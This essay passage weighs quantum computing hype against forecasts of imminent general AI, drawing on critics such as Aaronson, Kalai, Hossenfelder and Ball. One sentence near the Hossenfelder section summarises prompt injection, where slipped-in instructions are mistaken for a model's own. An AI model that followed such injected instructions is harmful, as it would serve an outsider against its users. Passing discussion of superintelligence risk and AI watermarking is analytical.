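Galitski also warned of fraud. A customer who rents a small quantum computer over the internet has no easy way to tell whether a $700 laptop is doing the work instead, and a bank that only wants a headline about quantum security might not care. He offered no evidence that anyone had committed such fraud. His greatest fear was that a collapse would damage the reputation of scientists in general. But he conceded that some of the start-ups were very good and that the excitement had produced ideas useful to basic science.

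In *Quantum computing + hype* (2021), a physicist also worries about investors who cannot tell science from fiction, but is more optimistic about the other concerns. Better job prospects may draw more people into physics overall, so quantum computing need not take them from other fields. The space race supports both views, since it brought wide benefits and then left the aerospace industry in a slump that lasted decades.

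Nikita Gourianov, a physicist at Oxford, argued in the *Financial Times* in August 2022 that quantum computing was a bubble. According to The Next Web's *Oxford scientist says greedy physicists have overhyped quantum computing* (2022), he accused physicists of exaggerating the technology's prospects to win venture capital and earn private-sector salaries for academic research. He told Tech Monitor that fourteen years of loose monetary policy had left investors with too much cash, and that he expected a "serious correction" over the next few years. In *This and Next Year’s Hype*, Peter Woit, a long-standing critic of hype in fundamental physics, quoted the essay's ending, in which Gourianov hoped that "the public will still listen to us physicists" after the bubble burst.

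Of these critics, Gourianov conceded the least. Aaronson, in *That Financial Times QC skepticism piece*, found that the essay contained not one positive word about quantum computing, although it did not claim that any law of physics rules out a large quantum computer. Aaronson agreed with much of the essay but objected to its claim that nobody had demonstrated a convincing strategy for overcoming errors, because theorists had worked out the strategy in the 1990s. It then required operations five or six orders of magnitude more reliable than anyone could perform, and by 2022 experimenters had improved reliability by about three orders of magnitude. He also thought that a quantum computer with no applications would be as scientifically worthwhile as the Large Hadron Collider, though he admitted that investors were hearing a very different story.

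Gourianov had also played down the importance of code-breaking because people could switch to encryption that resists quantum computers. In a comment on Aaronson's post, the computer scientist Ronald de Wolf pointed out that researchers had used an ordinary computer to break one prominent candidate, SIKE, weeks earlier. The correction Gourianov predicted had not reached IonQ by late 2025, when the stock market valued the company at $17 billion. He may still be right about the industry's value, since a bubble can last a long time, but investors who acted on his timing would have done badly.

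### Whether authors must prevent misreadings

*Future of Quantum Computing* (Aaronson, Childs and colleagues, 2025) is an account of an online panel that four quantum computing researchers held in November 2024. The sharpest disagreement was between Aaronson and Edward Farhi, a Google employee who helped invent the quantum approximate optimisation algorithm (QAOA). QAOA is a general method for finding good, though not necessarily perfect, answers to optimisation problems. Nobody has proved that it beats ordinary methods on problems of practical interest.

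The moderator asked when a heuristic, or untested rule of thumb, has convincingly shown a quantum advantage. Aaronson said that the best quantum heuristic must beat the best classical one, and that many papers never include this comparison. Farhi called this a narrow way to judge whether a paper is interesting. His group had found, for example, that the best settings for QAOA follow the same curves across quite different problems. This is useful to anyone running the algorithm, whether or not it beats a classical algorithm.

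Aaronson agreed that researchers may study whatever they like, but he thought that, besides avoiding false statements, authors must "anticipate and head off the way that claims are going to be misinterpreted". Every week he spoke to investors, funders or journalists who had seen the many papers on quantum image recognition or quantum finance and assumed that there must be a speedup. Companies had gone public on such claims and could cite papers in support.

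Farhi rejected this duty, which he called "Scott's Burden". "I do not care what people take away from my papers," he said. He cared that they were correct and of high quality, and did not monitor the more than 4,000 papers that cited QAOA. Aaronson answered that when some researchers refuse the burden, it doubles for the others.

Farhi is right that an algorithm can be worth studying for reasons other than how it compares with classical computers, and no author can prevent every misreading. But Aaronson asked only that the abstract say if an algorithm is limited to specially structured problems, or if a classical algorithm does the same job. An author can state this in one sentence, far more easily than an investor can discover it.

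### Why a square-root speedup is too small

Some quantum claims fail even if the hardware works perfectly. *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023) showed this for the square-root speedup of Grover's search algorithm, on which many proposed uses in optimisation, finance and machine learning depend. All three researchers listed Microsoft as an affiliation. The company is trying to build a quantum computer, and Troyer led that effort.

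Suppose a quantum computer has to run some checking procedure N times to solve a problem. Each run is called a query. With a square-root speedup, an ordinary computer needs about N² queries for the same problem. Let each query take M operations, and let one operation take a time tq on the quantum computer and tc on the ordinary one. The total times are then:

- quantum: N × M × tq
- ordinary: N² × M × tc

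The two are equal when N = tq / tc. On smaller problems the ordinary computer finishes first, and on larger ones the quantum computer does. Putting this value of N into the quantum time gives the break-even time:

T = M × tq² / tc

This example, whose figures are illustrative and not from the paper, assumes that each query takes 1,000 operations, that a quantum operation takes 10 microseconds, and that an ordinary chip averages 10⁻¹⁴ seconds per operation by doing many at once. The two machines then break even when the quantum computer needs a billion queries and the ordinary chip needs a billion billion. The break-even time T is 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. A single ordinary chip would finish first on any problem that the quantum computer could solve in less time than that.

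The paper's own figures are worse for the quantum computer. Hoefler and colleagues imagined a future machine with 10,000 logical qubits, also with operations of 10 microseconds. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers would take 200 such operations in a row, and error correction would take up so much of the machine that only 21 multiplications would fit on it at once. It would therefore do about 10,500 multiplications a second, compared with 550 trillion for a purpose-built ordinary chip. At those speeds, the formula gives a break-even time of about 58 days if each query is a single multiplication, and 158 years if it is a thousand. Troyer told Gent, in *Quantum Computing’s Hard, Cold Reality Check* (2023), that on problems big enough to be useful, the quantum computer would have to run for centuries or even millennia.

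Hoefler and colleagues also calculated how many operations each query could contain if the quantum computer was to break even within a million seconds, or about 12 days. With a cubic speedup, N quantum queries replace N³ ordinary ones, and with a quartic speedup they replace N⁴.

| Operation | Square-root speedup | Cubic speedup | Quartic speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit multiplication | 0.2 | 45,800 | 2.8 million |
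| 32-bit multiplication | 0.003 | 1,630 | 130,000 |
| Logic on single bits | 68 | 12.5 million | 712 million |

A square-root speedup leaves no room for even one multiplication, and the 68 single-bit operations it allows are too few to check anything interesting. A cubic speedup, which is somewhat larger, would cut the break-even time in the example above from 116 days to about five minutes.

Most of the paper's assumptions favour the quantum computer. The paper compares it with only one ordinary chip and leaves out several of the quantum computer's overheads. One assumption favours the ordinary chip, which is that it can do many parts of a query at once. If every step had to wait for the one before, the chip would be about 100,000 times slower, and the quantum computer could break even in time on queries of several thousand multiplications. Hoefler and colleagues consider this case extremely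 unrealistic.

Faster quantum hardware would also help a great deal, because tq is squared in the formula. If the imagined machine were a hundred times faster, the 158 years would shrink to about six days. But if it were competing with a thousand ordinary chips instead of one, the six days would become 16 years.

Aaronson accepts that break-even is a long way off. In a comment on his HSBC post, he put the break-even point at roughly trillions of candidate answers with known error-correction methods. The physicist Xavier Waintal has argued that the wait would be tens of millions of years. Aaronson replied in *Xavier Waintal responds (tl;dr Grover is still quadratically faster)* that Waintal's quarrel went far beyond Grover's algorithm. The dispute is partly about words, since "faster" can mean fewer steps on very large problems or an earlier answer to a problem someone has, which is what a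 bank needs. Aram Harrow of MIT suggested at the 2024 panel that a square-root speedup might still be useful as one part of a longer calculation whose other parts speed up much more.

None of this counts against the uses with exponential speedups. Hoefler and colleagues see huge potential in chemistry and materials science, and expect Shor's algorithm to be practical on a large enough machine.

### Doubts that large machines can work at all

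All the critics so far accept, or at least do not dispute, that a large, fault-tolerant quantum computer is possible in principle. A much smaller group thinks such a machine will never work. Its best-known members are Gil Kalai, an Israeli mathematician, and Mikhail Dyakonov, a physicist in Montpellier. If they are right, even the most careful promises about code-breaking and chemistry are false.

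One of Kalai's two arguments concerns errors that strike several qubits together. Error correction depends on errors being mostly independent. For example, an ordinary computer can protect a bit by storing three copies and taking a majority vote. If each copy fails independently 1% of the time, the vote is wrong about 0.03% of the time. But if the copies always fail together, the vote is wrong 1% of the time, which is no better than a single copy. Kalai conjectures that qubits linked by entanglement, the correlation that quantum computers rely on, must suffer correlated errors, which would arrive in bursts and defeat the correction. He calls this conjecture fairly speculative.

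His other argument does not depend on unusual noise. In *The Argument against Quantum Computers* (2019), Kalai argues that the output of noisy machines belongs to a class of very simple mathematical patterns, which ordinary computers can easily reproduce. Such machines would be too weak to achieve quantum supremacy or good error correction. In an April 2026 interview with Yuval Boger, an executive at the quantum computing company QuEra, Kalai predicted that efforts to reduce errors will therefore "hit a wall". He acknowledged that Google's 2019 experiment, if it stands, directly refutes this argument. He and his colleagues have examined the experiment closely and consider it inconclusive. Kalai does not ask governments to stop funding the field, because he thinks policy should follow the scientific consensus.

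In *Prospects for Quantum Computing*, Dyakonov (2014) noted that a machine with 1,000 qubits has about 10³⁰⁰ amplitudes, far more than there are particles in the universe, and that each can vary continuously. Theorists had proved that error correction works if errors are rare enough, but Dyakonov objected that the proof rests on assumptions that no physical device meets exactly. He wanted a list of how precisely each assumption must hold. He also challenged theorists to write out every operation needed to preserve a single qubit for 100 or 1,000 times its natural lifetime, so that anyone could test the procedure on a laptop.

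The standard reply is that nobody has to control 10³⁰⁰ amplitudes one by one, just as nobody who tosses 1,000 coins has to control the probability of each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible results. In 1995, Shor realised that any error on one qubit, however slight, is a combination of four cases: no error, a flip between 0 and 1, a flip in the sign of an amplitude, or both flips. A code that corrects the two flips therefore corrects every other error on that qubit too. The fault-tolerance theorem builds on this to show that if physical errors occur below a certain rate and are not too strongly correlated, adding physical qubits makes the logical ones as reliable as the user wants.

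According to Aaronson, the theorem means that known physics contains no fundamental obstacle to building the machine, given weak assumptions about the errors, though it does not prove that anyone can build it. If some unknown principle blocked every design, finding it would be a major discovery about the physical world. Dyakonov quotes a good reply from the computer scientist Leonid Levin, who argues that if progress simply stopped, the builders would have a machine that did not work and whose state was too complicated to measure, so they could not say which law of physics had failed.

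Progress has continued so far. Aaronson recalls that in the late 1990s, a two-qubit operation that worked half the time could get a paper into a leading journal. By 2024 several groups had reached success rates of 99.9%, and he estimates that error correction becomes clearly worthwhile at about 99.99%. In 2014 Dyakonov thought that going from five qubits to fifty presented "hardly surmountable" difficulties, but Google ran 53 five years later. Google's 2024 logical qubit is also a modest start on preserving a single qubit. In December 2025 Aaronson wrote in *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”* that the voice in his head asking whether Kalai might be right "can barely be heard".

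Craig Gidney, a quantum computing researcher at Google, cautioned in the comments that existing experiments would probably have missed some unpleasant surprises. If a logical qubit has an ordinary error about once in a thousand rounds of correction, a new kind of error that occurs once in a million rounds is very hard to notice. He plans to declare victory over Kalai when logical operations fail only about once in a trillion, and he gave at least a 90% chance that some group would manage this before 2030.

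### Five tests for a quantum claim

Critics who object to hype, rather than to the machine itself, apply roughly the same five tests. They ask whether the quantum computer beat the best classical alternative, whether the comparison covered the whole task, whether there is a reason to expect the gain to grow with problem size, whether anyone can check the output, and who profits from the claim.

It is hard to compare a quantum algorithm fairly with a classical one, because the best classical algorithm may not have been invented yet. For a couple of years, a quantum algorithm for recommending products to customers looked exponentially faster than any classical one. In 2018 Ewin Tang, then an undergraduate working with Aaronson, found a classical algorithm that removed the exponential gap. Harrow therefore trusts a comparison most when people had tried hard to solve the problem before anyone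 thought of using a quantum computer. Aaronson worries that excitement about quantum computers leads researchers to put great effort into a neglected problem and credit the quantum computer for their progress, when the same effort on classical algorithms might have achieved as much.

Researchers who claim a quantum advantage can guard against this by involving experts in classical computing. *A Framework for Quantum Advantage* (2025) recommends choosing test problems with these experts, publishing methods and data, and keeping a public table of the best quantum and classical results. Teams at IBM and the French company Pasqal commented on the paper.

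The time a quantum computer needs for a task includes loading the data and reading out the answer. Hoefler and colleagues estimate that their imagined quantum computer could read a billion bits a second, which is 10,000 times slower than an ordinary chip. It would need more than two hours to load a terabyte, which the ordinary chip could load in less than a second. A quantum computer therefore cannot search a database faster than an ordinary computer if it must first read the database, and an exponential speedup on a large set of equations disappears if it has to load all the numbers or read out the full solution. Quantum computers are best suited to problems that have little data and need a great deal of calculation.

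The customer's task may also be larger than the part a quantum computer speeds up. Philipp Harbach of the German drug company Merck KGaA told Gent that most of the company's chemistry problems involve screening many candidate molecules quickly, and that approximate answers are good enough. A machine that calculates one molecule very precisely would not help much with this screening.

A quantum advantage is more convincing if it grows with the size of the problem and someone can explain why. Aaronson points out that any physical system is good at settling into its own lowest-energy state, so a device that beats a computer by a fixed factor at predicting the device's own behaviour proves little. Shor's algorithm, by contrast, factors numbers of any length in the same way. *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) counts the algorithm as strong evidence of an advantage because it provably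 works and classical methods have kept failing to match it. However, nobody has proved that ordinary computers cannot factor quickly.

Farhi disputes the need for an explanation. His group calculated that QAOA outperforms the best classical algorithm with a comparable guarantee on one standard problem in physics, and he says nobody on the team has any idea why. At the panel he called understanding "a false idol". Aaronson replied that a field with results as dramatic as generative AI's could do without understanding, but that quantum computing had speedups only for very specialised problems. A proof like Farhi's can stand in for an explanation because it establishes what happens as the problem grows. HSBC's bond predictions do so poorly on this test because they are an unexplained result from a single experiment, which cannot show what happens at larger sizes.

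Some outputs are easy to check. Anyone can multiply two factors to see whether they give the original number. At the panel, Andrew Childs of the University of Maryland added that if a quantum computer helped to design a better superconductor, people could make the material and use it. Random circuit sampling is much harder to check, since nobody can directly verify the hardest cases. According to *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation*, machines that can run a million to a billion operations should allow claims that ordinary computers can check, for instance by factoring specially chosen numbers. In *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail* (2026), Aaronson named several recent experiments as strong candidates for a quantum advantage that others can verify.

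Disclosing a financial interest is the easiest test to pass. In *Separating quantum hype from quantum reality* (2022), a reply to Gourianov in the *Financial Times*, an Oxford professor began by saying that he was far from an objective bystander because he had cofounded a quantum computing company. He then wrote that such companies generally were not making money yet and that machines with a real impact might take until the end of the decade. Readers who know about a financial interest can decide how much checking a claim needs, but the interest does not make the claim false. Hoefler and colleagues, for example, argued against many of the uses that a company like Microsoft might have wanted to sell.

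Critics can have financial interests too. After Aaronson attacked IonQ's marketing, an IonQ shareholder accused him on Twitter of trying to profit, perhaps by betting against the companies he criticised. Aaronson had said in September 2025 that he held no quantum investments, partly to keep his independence. That was no longer true by July 2026, when he announced his start-up investments.

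## The case that claims of imminent general AI repeat the quantum pattern

The claims about general AI may sound familiar to anyone who has learned to ask these questions about quantum computers. But few people have made that comparison in print, and most of them treat AI as the bad example and warn quantum researchers not to follow it.

### Ball's essay

The science writer Philip Ball made one of the strongest statements of this view in *AI is a bubble that is going to burst*, in autumn 2025. Ball trained in chemistry and physics and was an editor at *Nature* for many years. He thought that AI companies had inflated a bubble partly by investing in one another, so that trouble at one could spread to the rest. He wrote that every new technology attracts hype, but he found it remarkable how thoroughly these companies had managed to "hoodwink the press, governments and investors".

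Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said general AI was close. Ball, who defined it as machines that can match or outdo people at any cognitive task, replied, "It isn't." He gave two reasons. Companies claim that AI works like the human mind and will reach human ability just by being made bigger, which he said cognitive scientists know to be absurdly naive. Chatbots also imitate conversation so well that people credit them with an understanding they don't have.

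Much of Ball's other evidence is about money. He cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) report finding that 95% of businesses using AI had seen no return from it. This is a good reason to worry about share prices, but it is weak evidence about when general AI will arrive, because a firm can fail to profit from a tool that is improving quickly.

Ball had better support for his doubts about scaling. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, reported a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which more than three-quarters of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general AI. Companies may find another way to build it, though.

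Ball discusses quantum computing only at the end. He hopes people will learn from the AI bubble, because the quantum industry might be the next to promise too much, even though its machines could prove very valuable for only a fairly limited range of problems. He uses AI as a warning about quantum computing and does not offer the quantum record as a reason to doubt AI.

Ball also posted the essay on his own site, as *When the bubble bursts*, where a software engineer replied that AI already greatly shortened parts of their work, although nobody had trained it specifically for that. The engineer also pointed to AI's progress on hard mathematics, and agreed that there was a bubble but expected something useful to survive it. The point about mathematics has since gained support, because about a year later Turturean proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture with the help of an AI model.

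### Other comparisons

Joan Etude Arrow, founder of the Quantum Ethics Project, draws a similar lesson from an older AI boom. In *Quantum Particulars Guest Column*, which had appeared by May 2024, Arrow recalls that researchers founded the field of AI at a summer meeting at Dartmouth College in 1956 and soon promised human-level machines, though their computers still ran on vacuum tubes. The funding lasted until 1974 and then stayed meagre for decades, a period known as the AI winter. Arrow fears that quantum researchers are inviting a similar loss of funding.

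This history is also a problem for sceptics of general AI. By Arrow's account, the early researchers overpromised about fifty years before the hardware could deliver, and modern AI then succeeded. They were right that the technology would become powerful, though their dates were badly wrong.

Two other writers draw lessons from AI for quantum computing. In Scientific American's *Quantum Confusion Keeps Coming with Qubits*, a reporter who has covered the field since 1997 warned that chip announcements and Wall Street excitement threatened to create a new bubble just as the AI one was fading. Chris Ferrie, a quantum researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, is concerned with ethics rather than hype, and thinks developers of quantum AI can learn from the harm ordinary AI has already done.

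Kowatek's *Why AI firms should follow the example of quantum computing research*, a reposted editorial, accuses people in both fields of hyping their products. But it praises quantum companies for still publishing peer-reviewed research, which the big AI firms have nearly stopped doing. It also describes current quantum computers as essentially useless, whereas AI firms can charge a monthly fee for their products. Having paying customers doesn't show that general AI is near, but few quantum companies have had anything comparable to sell.

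The physicist and science writer Chad Orzel comes close to calling both fields hype. Orzel (2025), in *Quantum Is Not the Answer to AI*, puts "QC" and "AI" in scare quotes to separate what companies sell from the science. When people asked him whether AI needs quantum computers, he answered that today's AI requires an enormous number of ordinary calculations, which a few slow qubits would only make slower. He advised that anyone who calls quantum computing the key to AI is someone "you can stop listening to". The claim is common enough that "Enable artificial general intelligence (AGI)" has a square on Intro to Quantum's *Quantum Hype Bingo*, a card of stock sales phrases. Orzel doubted that the AI of 2025 was intelligent in any broad sense, but he made no forecast about general AI.

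Das Sarma, the condensed matter physicist who attacked the commercial timelines, made the comparison in a single line of a March 2022 essay, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He wrote that quantum computing "probably ranks only below AI in terms of hype". In the same essay he said he was no expert in AI.

Kalai, a mathematician and critic of quantum hype who expects quantum computers to fail, drew no parallel between quantum computing and AI when he spoke to Boger (2026) in *Why noise may doom quantum computers*. He said that AI might replace mathematicians, and that this prospect did not devastate him because he was curious to learn the answers to the problems he cares about.

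The physicists Galitski, Gourianov and Dyakonov became known as critics for writing about quantum computing, which is not evidence of what they think about general AI. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Case Against Quantum Computing*, Dyakonov mentions AI as one of the fields that quantum computers are supposed to transform. Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, discussed quantum computing and nuclear fusion together in *This and Next Year's Hype*, but a commenter, not Woit, brought up AI, saying that people had vastly overhyped it in the 1980s.

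Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, has written about both quantum computing and AI. In 2025 he published a book attacking Silicon Valley's visions of the future. In an interview for Singularity Weblog, *Adam Becker on More Everything Forever and Big Tech's Future Myths*, he described "AI overlords" as one of several distractions from the present. He has also asked in Scientific American whether quantum computers will really change the world, but writing about both fields does not mean that he draws conclusions about one from the other.

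### Hossenfelder on both fields

Sabine Hossenfelder, a theoretical physicist with a large YouTube audience, doubts many of the promises made for quantum computing and general AI, but she doesn't treat the hype about them as the same.

In June 2024 she reviewed a 165-page essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expected AI to exceed human intelligence at almost every task by 2027. She remarked in Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024) that his forecast was perhaps unsurprising, because he had just founded an investment firm focused on general AI. But she agreed with much of it, and thought AI would outsmart people before long, mostly because human brains are slow and make constant mistakes. She expected AI to start improving its own algorithms soon afterwards.

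Hossenfelder disagreed on physical grounds with Aschenbrenner about the "intelligence explosion", in which AI that improves itself would bring extremely rapid progress in science, technology and society. Aschenbrenner expected the most advanced AI to need 10 gigawatts of power by 2028 and 100 by 2030, and a typical power plant supplies about one. AI companies had also used much of the text available online, and much of the remaining knowledge was in people's heads or in the properties of physical objects. Aschenbrenner proposed to collect new data with robots, which would build factories for more robots. Hossenfelder asked who would mine and transport the materials, and thought that a robot revolution would take decades.

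Her scepticism was therefore about how fast the world could change. She thought that governments were dramatically underestimating general AI, and she largely agreed with Aschenbrenner about its security risks. She also took seriously the danger that people could not make a superintelligence share their values, but thought the danger of humans using one to rule the world was more urgent.

She later became more doubtful about existing AI models. In her description of a video, reproduced on Video Highlight's *Current AI Models have 3 Unfixable Problems*, she rejects the idea that they will eventually reason like people. The video dates from September 2025 or later, since it discusses a paper from that month. According to the site's summary, one problem is prompt injection, in which someone slips new instructions into the text a model reads and the model cannot distinguish them from its original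 instructions. Another is that models do badly on questions unlike their training data. She still thought new kinds of AI might reach human level, according to the summary.

Her doubts about quantum computing have also grown. Hein (2025), in *Sabine has the science you're after*, described her video *In Which I Lose Faith In Quantum Computing* in October 2025. By his account, she thought that quantum computers would have few applications even if engineers could scale them up, and that for now AI was better at much of what they might have done.

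HackerNoon's *AI will not kill quantum computing* replies to another of Hossenfelder's videos, in which she argued that AI was pushing the point at which quantum computers overtake ordinary ones into the very far future.

She had not changed her mind by April 2026. In a video description copied by digifella's *Quantum Computing's Diminishing Advantage* (2026), she wrote that the supposed quantum advantage "continues to dry up". A machine-written summary on the same page gives the example of the FeMo-cofactor, a molecule some bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into a usable form. Calculating its lowest energy had long been a showcase task for future quantum computers, but researchers at Caltech had now done it accurately on a cluster of ordinary computers.

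Part of Hossenfelder's case against quantum computing thus depends on AI working well. She does not dismiss AI as the same empty promise, and doing so would contradict that part of her case.

### Kaku's opposite ranking

The string theorist Michio Kaku ranks the two fields the other way round. He said in an interview that chatbots splice together pieces of human writing from the web and pass off the result as their own (Hetzner 2023, *Top physicist says chatbots are just 'glorified tape recorders'*). He also said, correctly, that they had trouble telling truth from falsehood. But his description of splicing does not fit the proof that Turturean found with an AI model in 2026, which was not on the web.

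Kaku thought the real revolution would be quantum computing, the subject of his latest book. His publisher had advertised the book with the claim, quoted by Woit, that there is "not a single problem humanity faces that couldn't be addressed by quantum computing".

Kaku asked viewers to imagine a mouse in a maze. An ordinary computer checks the routes one at a time, he said, while a quantum computer "instantly analyzes all possible trajectories simultaneously". This repeats the old claim that quantum computers try every answer at once, but measuring the machine would reveal only one route, picked at random. An ordinary program doesn't have to try every route either, because it can mark the junctions it has visited and avoid exploring them twice. Aaronson, who has long objected to this claim, thinks quantum optimists may be "in for a rude awakening", according to Scientific American.

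In 2023 Kaku dismissed AI while repeating the best-known error about quantum computing, which he was promoting at the time. A physicist who dismisses AI may therefore not be cautious in general.

### The argument by premises

These writers supply parts of an argument that none of them sets out in full. In its strongest form, it runs as follows:

1. People who sell AI gain when others believe that general AI is near.
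2. They define general AI loosely.
3. Their dates slip.
4. They present narrow demonstrations as signs of general ability.
5. Outsiders cannot check their claims.
6. Quantum claims with these features earned a discount, so claims that general AI is near deserve the same one.

There is strong evidence that AI companies gain from optimism. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) reports that by December 2025, technology companies were each spending $72 billion to $125 billion a year on computing for AI. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield that businesses had made big investments "and they have to pay off". He suspected that their talk of danger served the same purpose. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* adds that the promise of imminent general AI skews public debates about AI's effects on society.

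Such incentives can distort forecasts even if nobody lies. Woit explained how in a comment about nuclear fusion. If investors fund only companies that promise a reactor in ten years, those that give a longer estimate close, and the public hears only from the rest. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge gave Barfield a more innocent explanation for AI companies' optimism. Under his account, people who already believe in the technology are more likely to work there. Barfield also names two prominent academics, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who warn about the dangers of powerful AI.

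The charge that general AI is loosely defined is also well supported. In February 2025 Altman wrote that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has instead described AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. On 25 July 2026 Altman said that "we are now, like, in the singularity", a term usually reserved for the intelligence explosion. Academics quoted in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) disagreed because AI could not yet learn as it went along or make itself smarter.

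Quantum computing has clearer targets than general AI. Arrow proposes scoring an algorithm by dividing the number of qubits on which it has run successfully by the number it would need to beat ordinary computers. An algorithm that needs 100 qubits and has run on 7 scores 7%. Nobody can calculate such a score for general AI because there is no agreed number to divide by.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor of the University of Edinburgh goes further. She thinks general intelligence refers to nothing real, and compares it to phlogiston, a substance chemists once wrongly believed escaped from things as they burned. A physicist replies in 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* that general AI still makes sense as a product. A word processor has no single scientific essence either, but it took over many office tasks. General AI would take over enough intellectual work that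 employers stopped hiring people for it. That definition leaves borderline cases unclear, but it describes something that could happen.

Many past AI forecasts have missed their dates, and Hossenfelder lists three. In 1960 the computer scientist and economist Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. In the 1970s Marvin Minsky thought human-level AI was a few years away, and in 1993 Vernor Vinge expected the singularity within thirty years. In quantum computing, Microsoft similarly suggested in 2018 that it would have a commercial machine within five years.

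The recent forecasts are harder to judge. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame*, mocks Amodei for saying in October 2024 that Nobel-level AI could arrive as early as 2026. But 2026 was only the earliest likely date, so a later arrival would not strictly prove him wrong. Amodei's co-founder Jack Clark was bolder, expecting such systems in late 2026 or early 2027, and that period has not yet ended. Hossenfelder herself provides the most direct objection to relying on old failures. She concluded from her list that researchers overestimate how fast the world can change, but she still expected AI to outsmart people soon.

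Critics can point to real cases of narrow results presented as broader ones. Ball's example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which won its makers a Nobel Prize and is useful to scientists. Drug developers ridiculed headlines saying it would revolutionise drug discovery. Google's random circuit sampling was similarly impressive but narrow.

This premise fits language models less well, because people use the same model to write software, answer questions and work on mathematics. Sycamore could not have moved from generating random strings to chemistry in this way. A sceptic can accept that language models succeed at many tasks and still doubt that they are close to general AI, which would have to succeed at nearly all of them.

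Physicists' training may also make them suspicious of AI. They learn that a model with enough adjustable numbers can fit any data, errors included, and then predict badly, which is called overfitting. Language models have a vast number of adjustable numbers. The physicist who writes 4gravitons found this fishy, and was disturbed to learn that adding more of them can make a model's predictions worse and then better again. The blogger eventually decided that there was no paradox. The rule of thumb against using too many adjustable numbers works well in physics, but it had made AI look more suspect than it was. Something as complicated as human behaviour may need a very complicated model, and predictions can get worse for a while if the model is badly chosen.

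Whether outsiders can check a claim depends on what the company has released. Google published the circuits and samples from its 2019 experiment, which let others refute its estimate of 10,000 years. An AI company that reports what an unreleased model can do, without publishing its methods, gives outsiders much less to work with. The premise is well supported in such cases, but weak for models that anyone can use. When the blogger at 4gravitons looked into a scientific result from an AI company, the company had not shared the model's logs, but it had used a publicly available model, so other scientists could try similar problems. A mathematical proof is even easier to check, because readers can follow the steps regardless of who or what wrote them.

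Even for quantum computing, the size of the discount is disputed. In 2026 the philosopher Amit Hagar argued that ordinary computers or new theory had undone all but one of the flagship demonstrations of quantum advantage on noisy machines within eighteen months. Aaronson rejects that conclusion. Promises of near-term profit from quantum computers have fared worse than claims about physics experiments, so the same discount would not suit both.

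A company's forecast about an unreleased AI product has most of the five features on the list, while a forecast from a scientist with nothing to sell may have only the loose definition. Even all five features together are only a reason to give the speaker's word less weight, and showing that general AI is far away requires evidence about AI itself.

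## The case of quantum critics who take general AI and its dangers seriously

Aaronson has spent about two decades telling people to discount what they hear about quantum computers, and for years he was also one of the firmest doubters of AI. In mid-September, however, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that Eliezer Yudkowsky had been right, and he himself wrong, about the greatest challenge civilisation would face in our lifetimes. Yudkowsky has warned since the 2000s that a superintelligent AI would probably wipe out humanity.

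### From "centuries" to a job at OpenAI

Aaronson (2008), in *The Singularity Is Far*, responded to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to be uploading their brains to computers by about 2045. Aaronson guessed that human-level AI would take "many more centuries or millennia", though he allowed for surprises. He argued that researchers could not yet answer far easier questions, and that progress in fields such as transport and energy seemed to be slowing down. He had also worked on AI as a student, programming robots to play football, and had learned much more about making robots pass a ball than about intelligence. He added that the further off a goal is, the more likely people are to discover on the way that it was the wrong one. He said this was also true of quantum computers, and was one reason he had never assumed that anyone could build them.

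Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was mistaking his ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far away. Flight and atomic energy, he wrote, had looked fifty years off or impossible even when they were five years off. On the economist Robin Hanson's blog, a reader of *Aaronson on Singularity* complained that Aaronson had not justified "centuries". They had a point. If nobody knows how to reach a goal, the honest estimate is "I don't know", which is what Aaronson has always said about when a useful quantum computer will arrive. For AI he gave a timescale, though only when pressing himself for a guess, and it now looks badly wrong.

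In 2022 Aaronson took a two-year leave from his university to work at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. His best-known result there was a way to watermark text. A language model chooses each word partly at random, and Aaronson's method replaces the random numbers with numbers calculated from a secret key. The text reads the same, but anyone with the key can detect a statistical pattern in it. OpenAI never used the method, partly because it feared that customers would leave for a rival. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson (2025) recalled colleagues telling him that they cared about stopping a superintelligence from wiping out humanity, not about stopping students from cheating. He answered that the work raised the more general question of whether people can mark an AI so that its output is always recognisable.

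During that leave, in March 2023, Aaronson's *Why am I not terrified of AI?* made one of the few direct comparisons between quantum hype and AI. He supposed that colleagues who dismissed AI felt the same frustration he felt when explaining "for the billionth time" why a headline about noisy quantum computers was wrong. But he wrote that events had largely proved him right about quantum computers and had already proved many of the AI doubters wrong. He explained the difference by arguing that a quantum computer has to beat the best ordinary computer at some practical problem before it is useful, whereas an AI that writes or draws only as well as an average human already changes the world.

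This is a good explanation of why AI companies found paying customers and quantum companies mostly did not. It doesn't show that AI will match the best humans, or that it would be dangerous if it did.

Aaronson was fairly calm about the danger. He put the chance at about 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and thought the race at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity. He favoured continuing "with extreme caution". He described part of his reason as emotional. Being told to fear a mind because it was cleverer than his reminded him of school bullies who picked on clever children.

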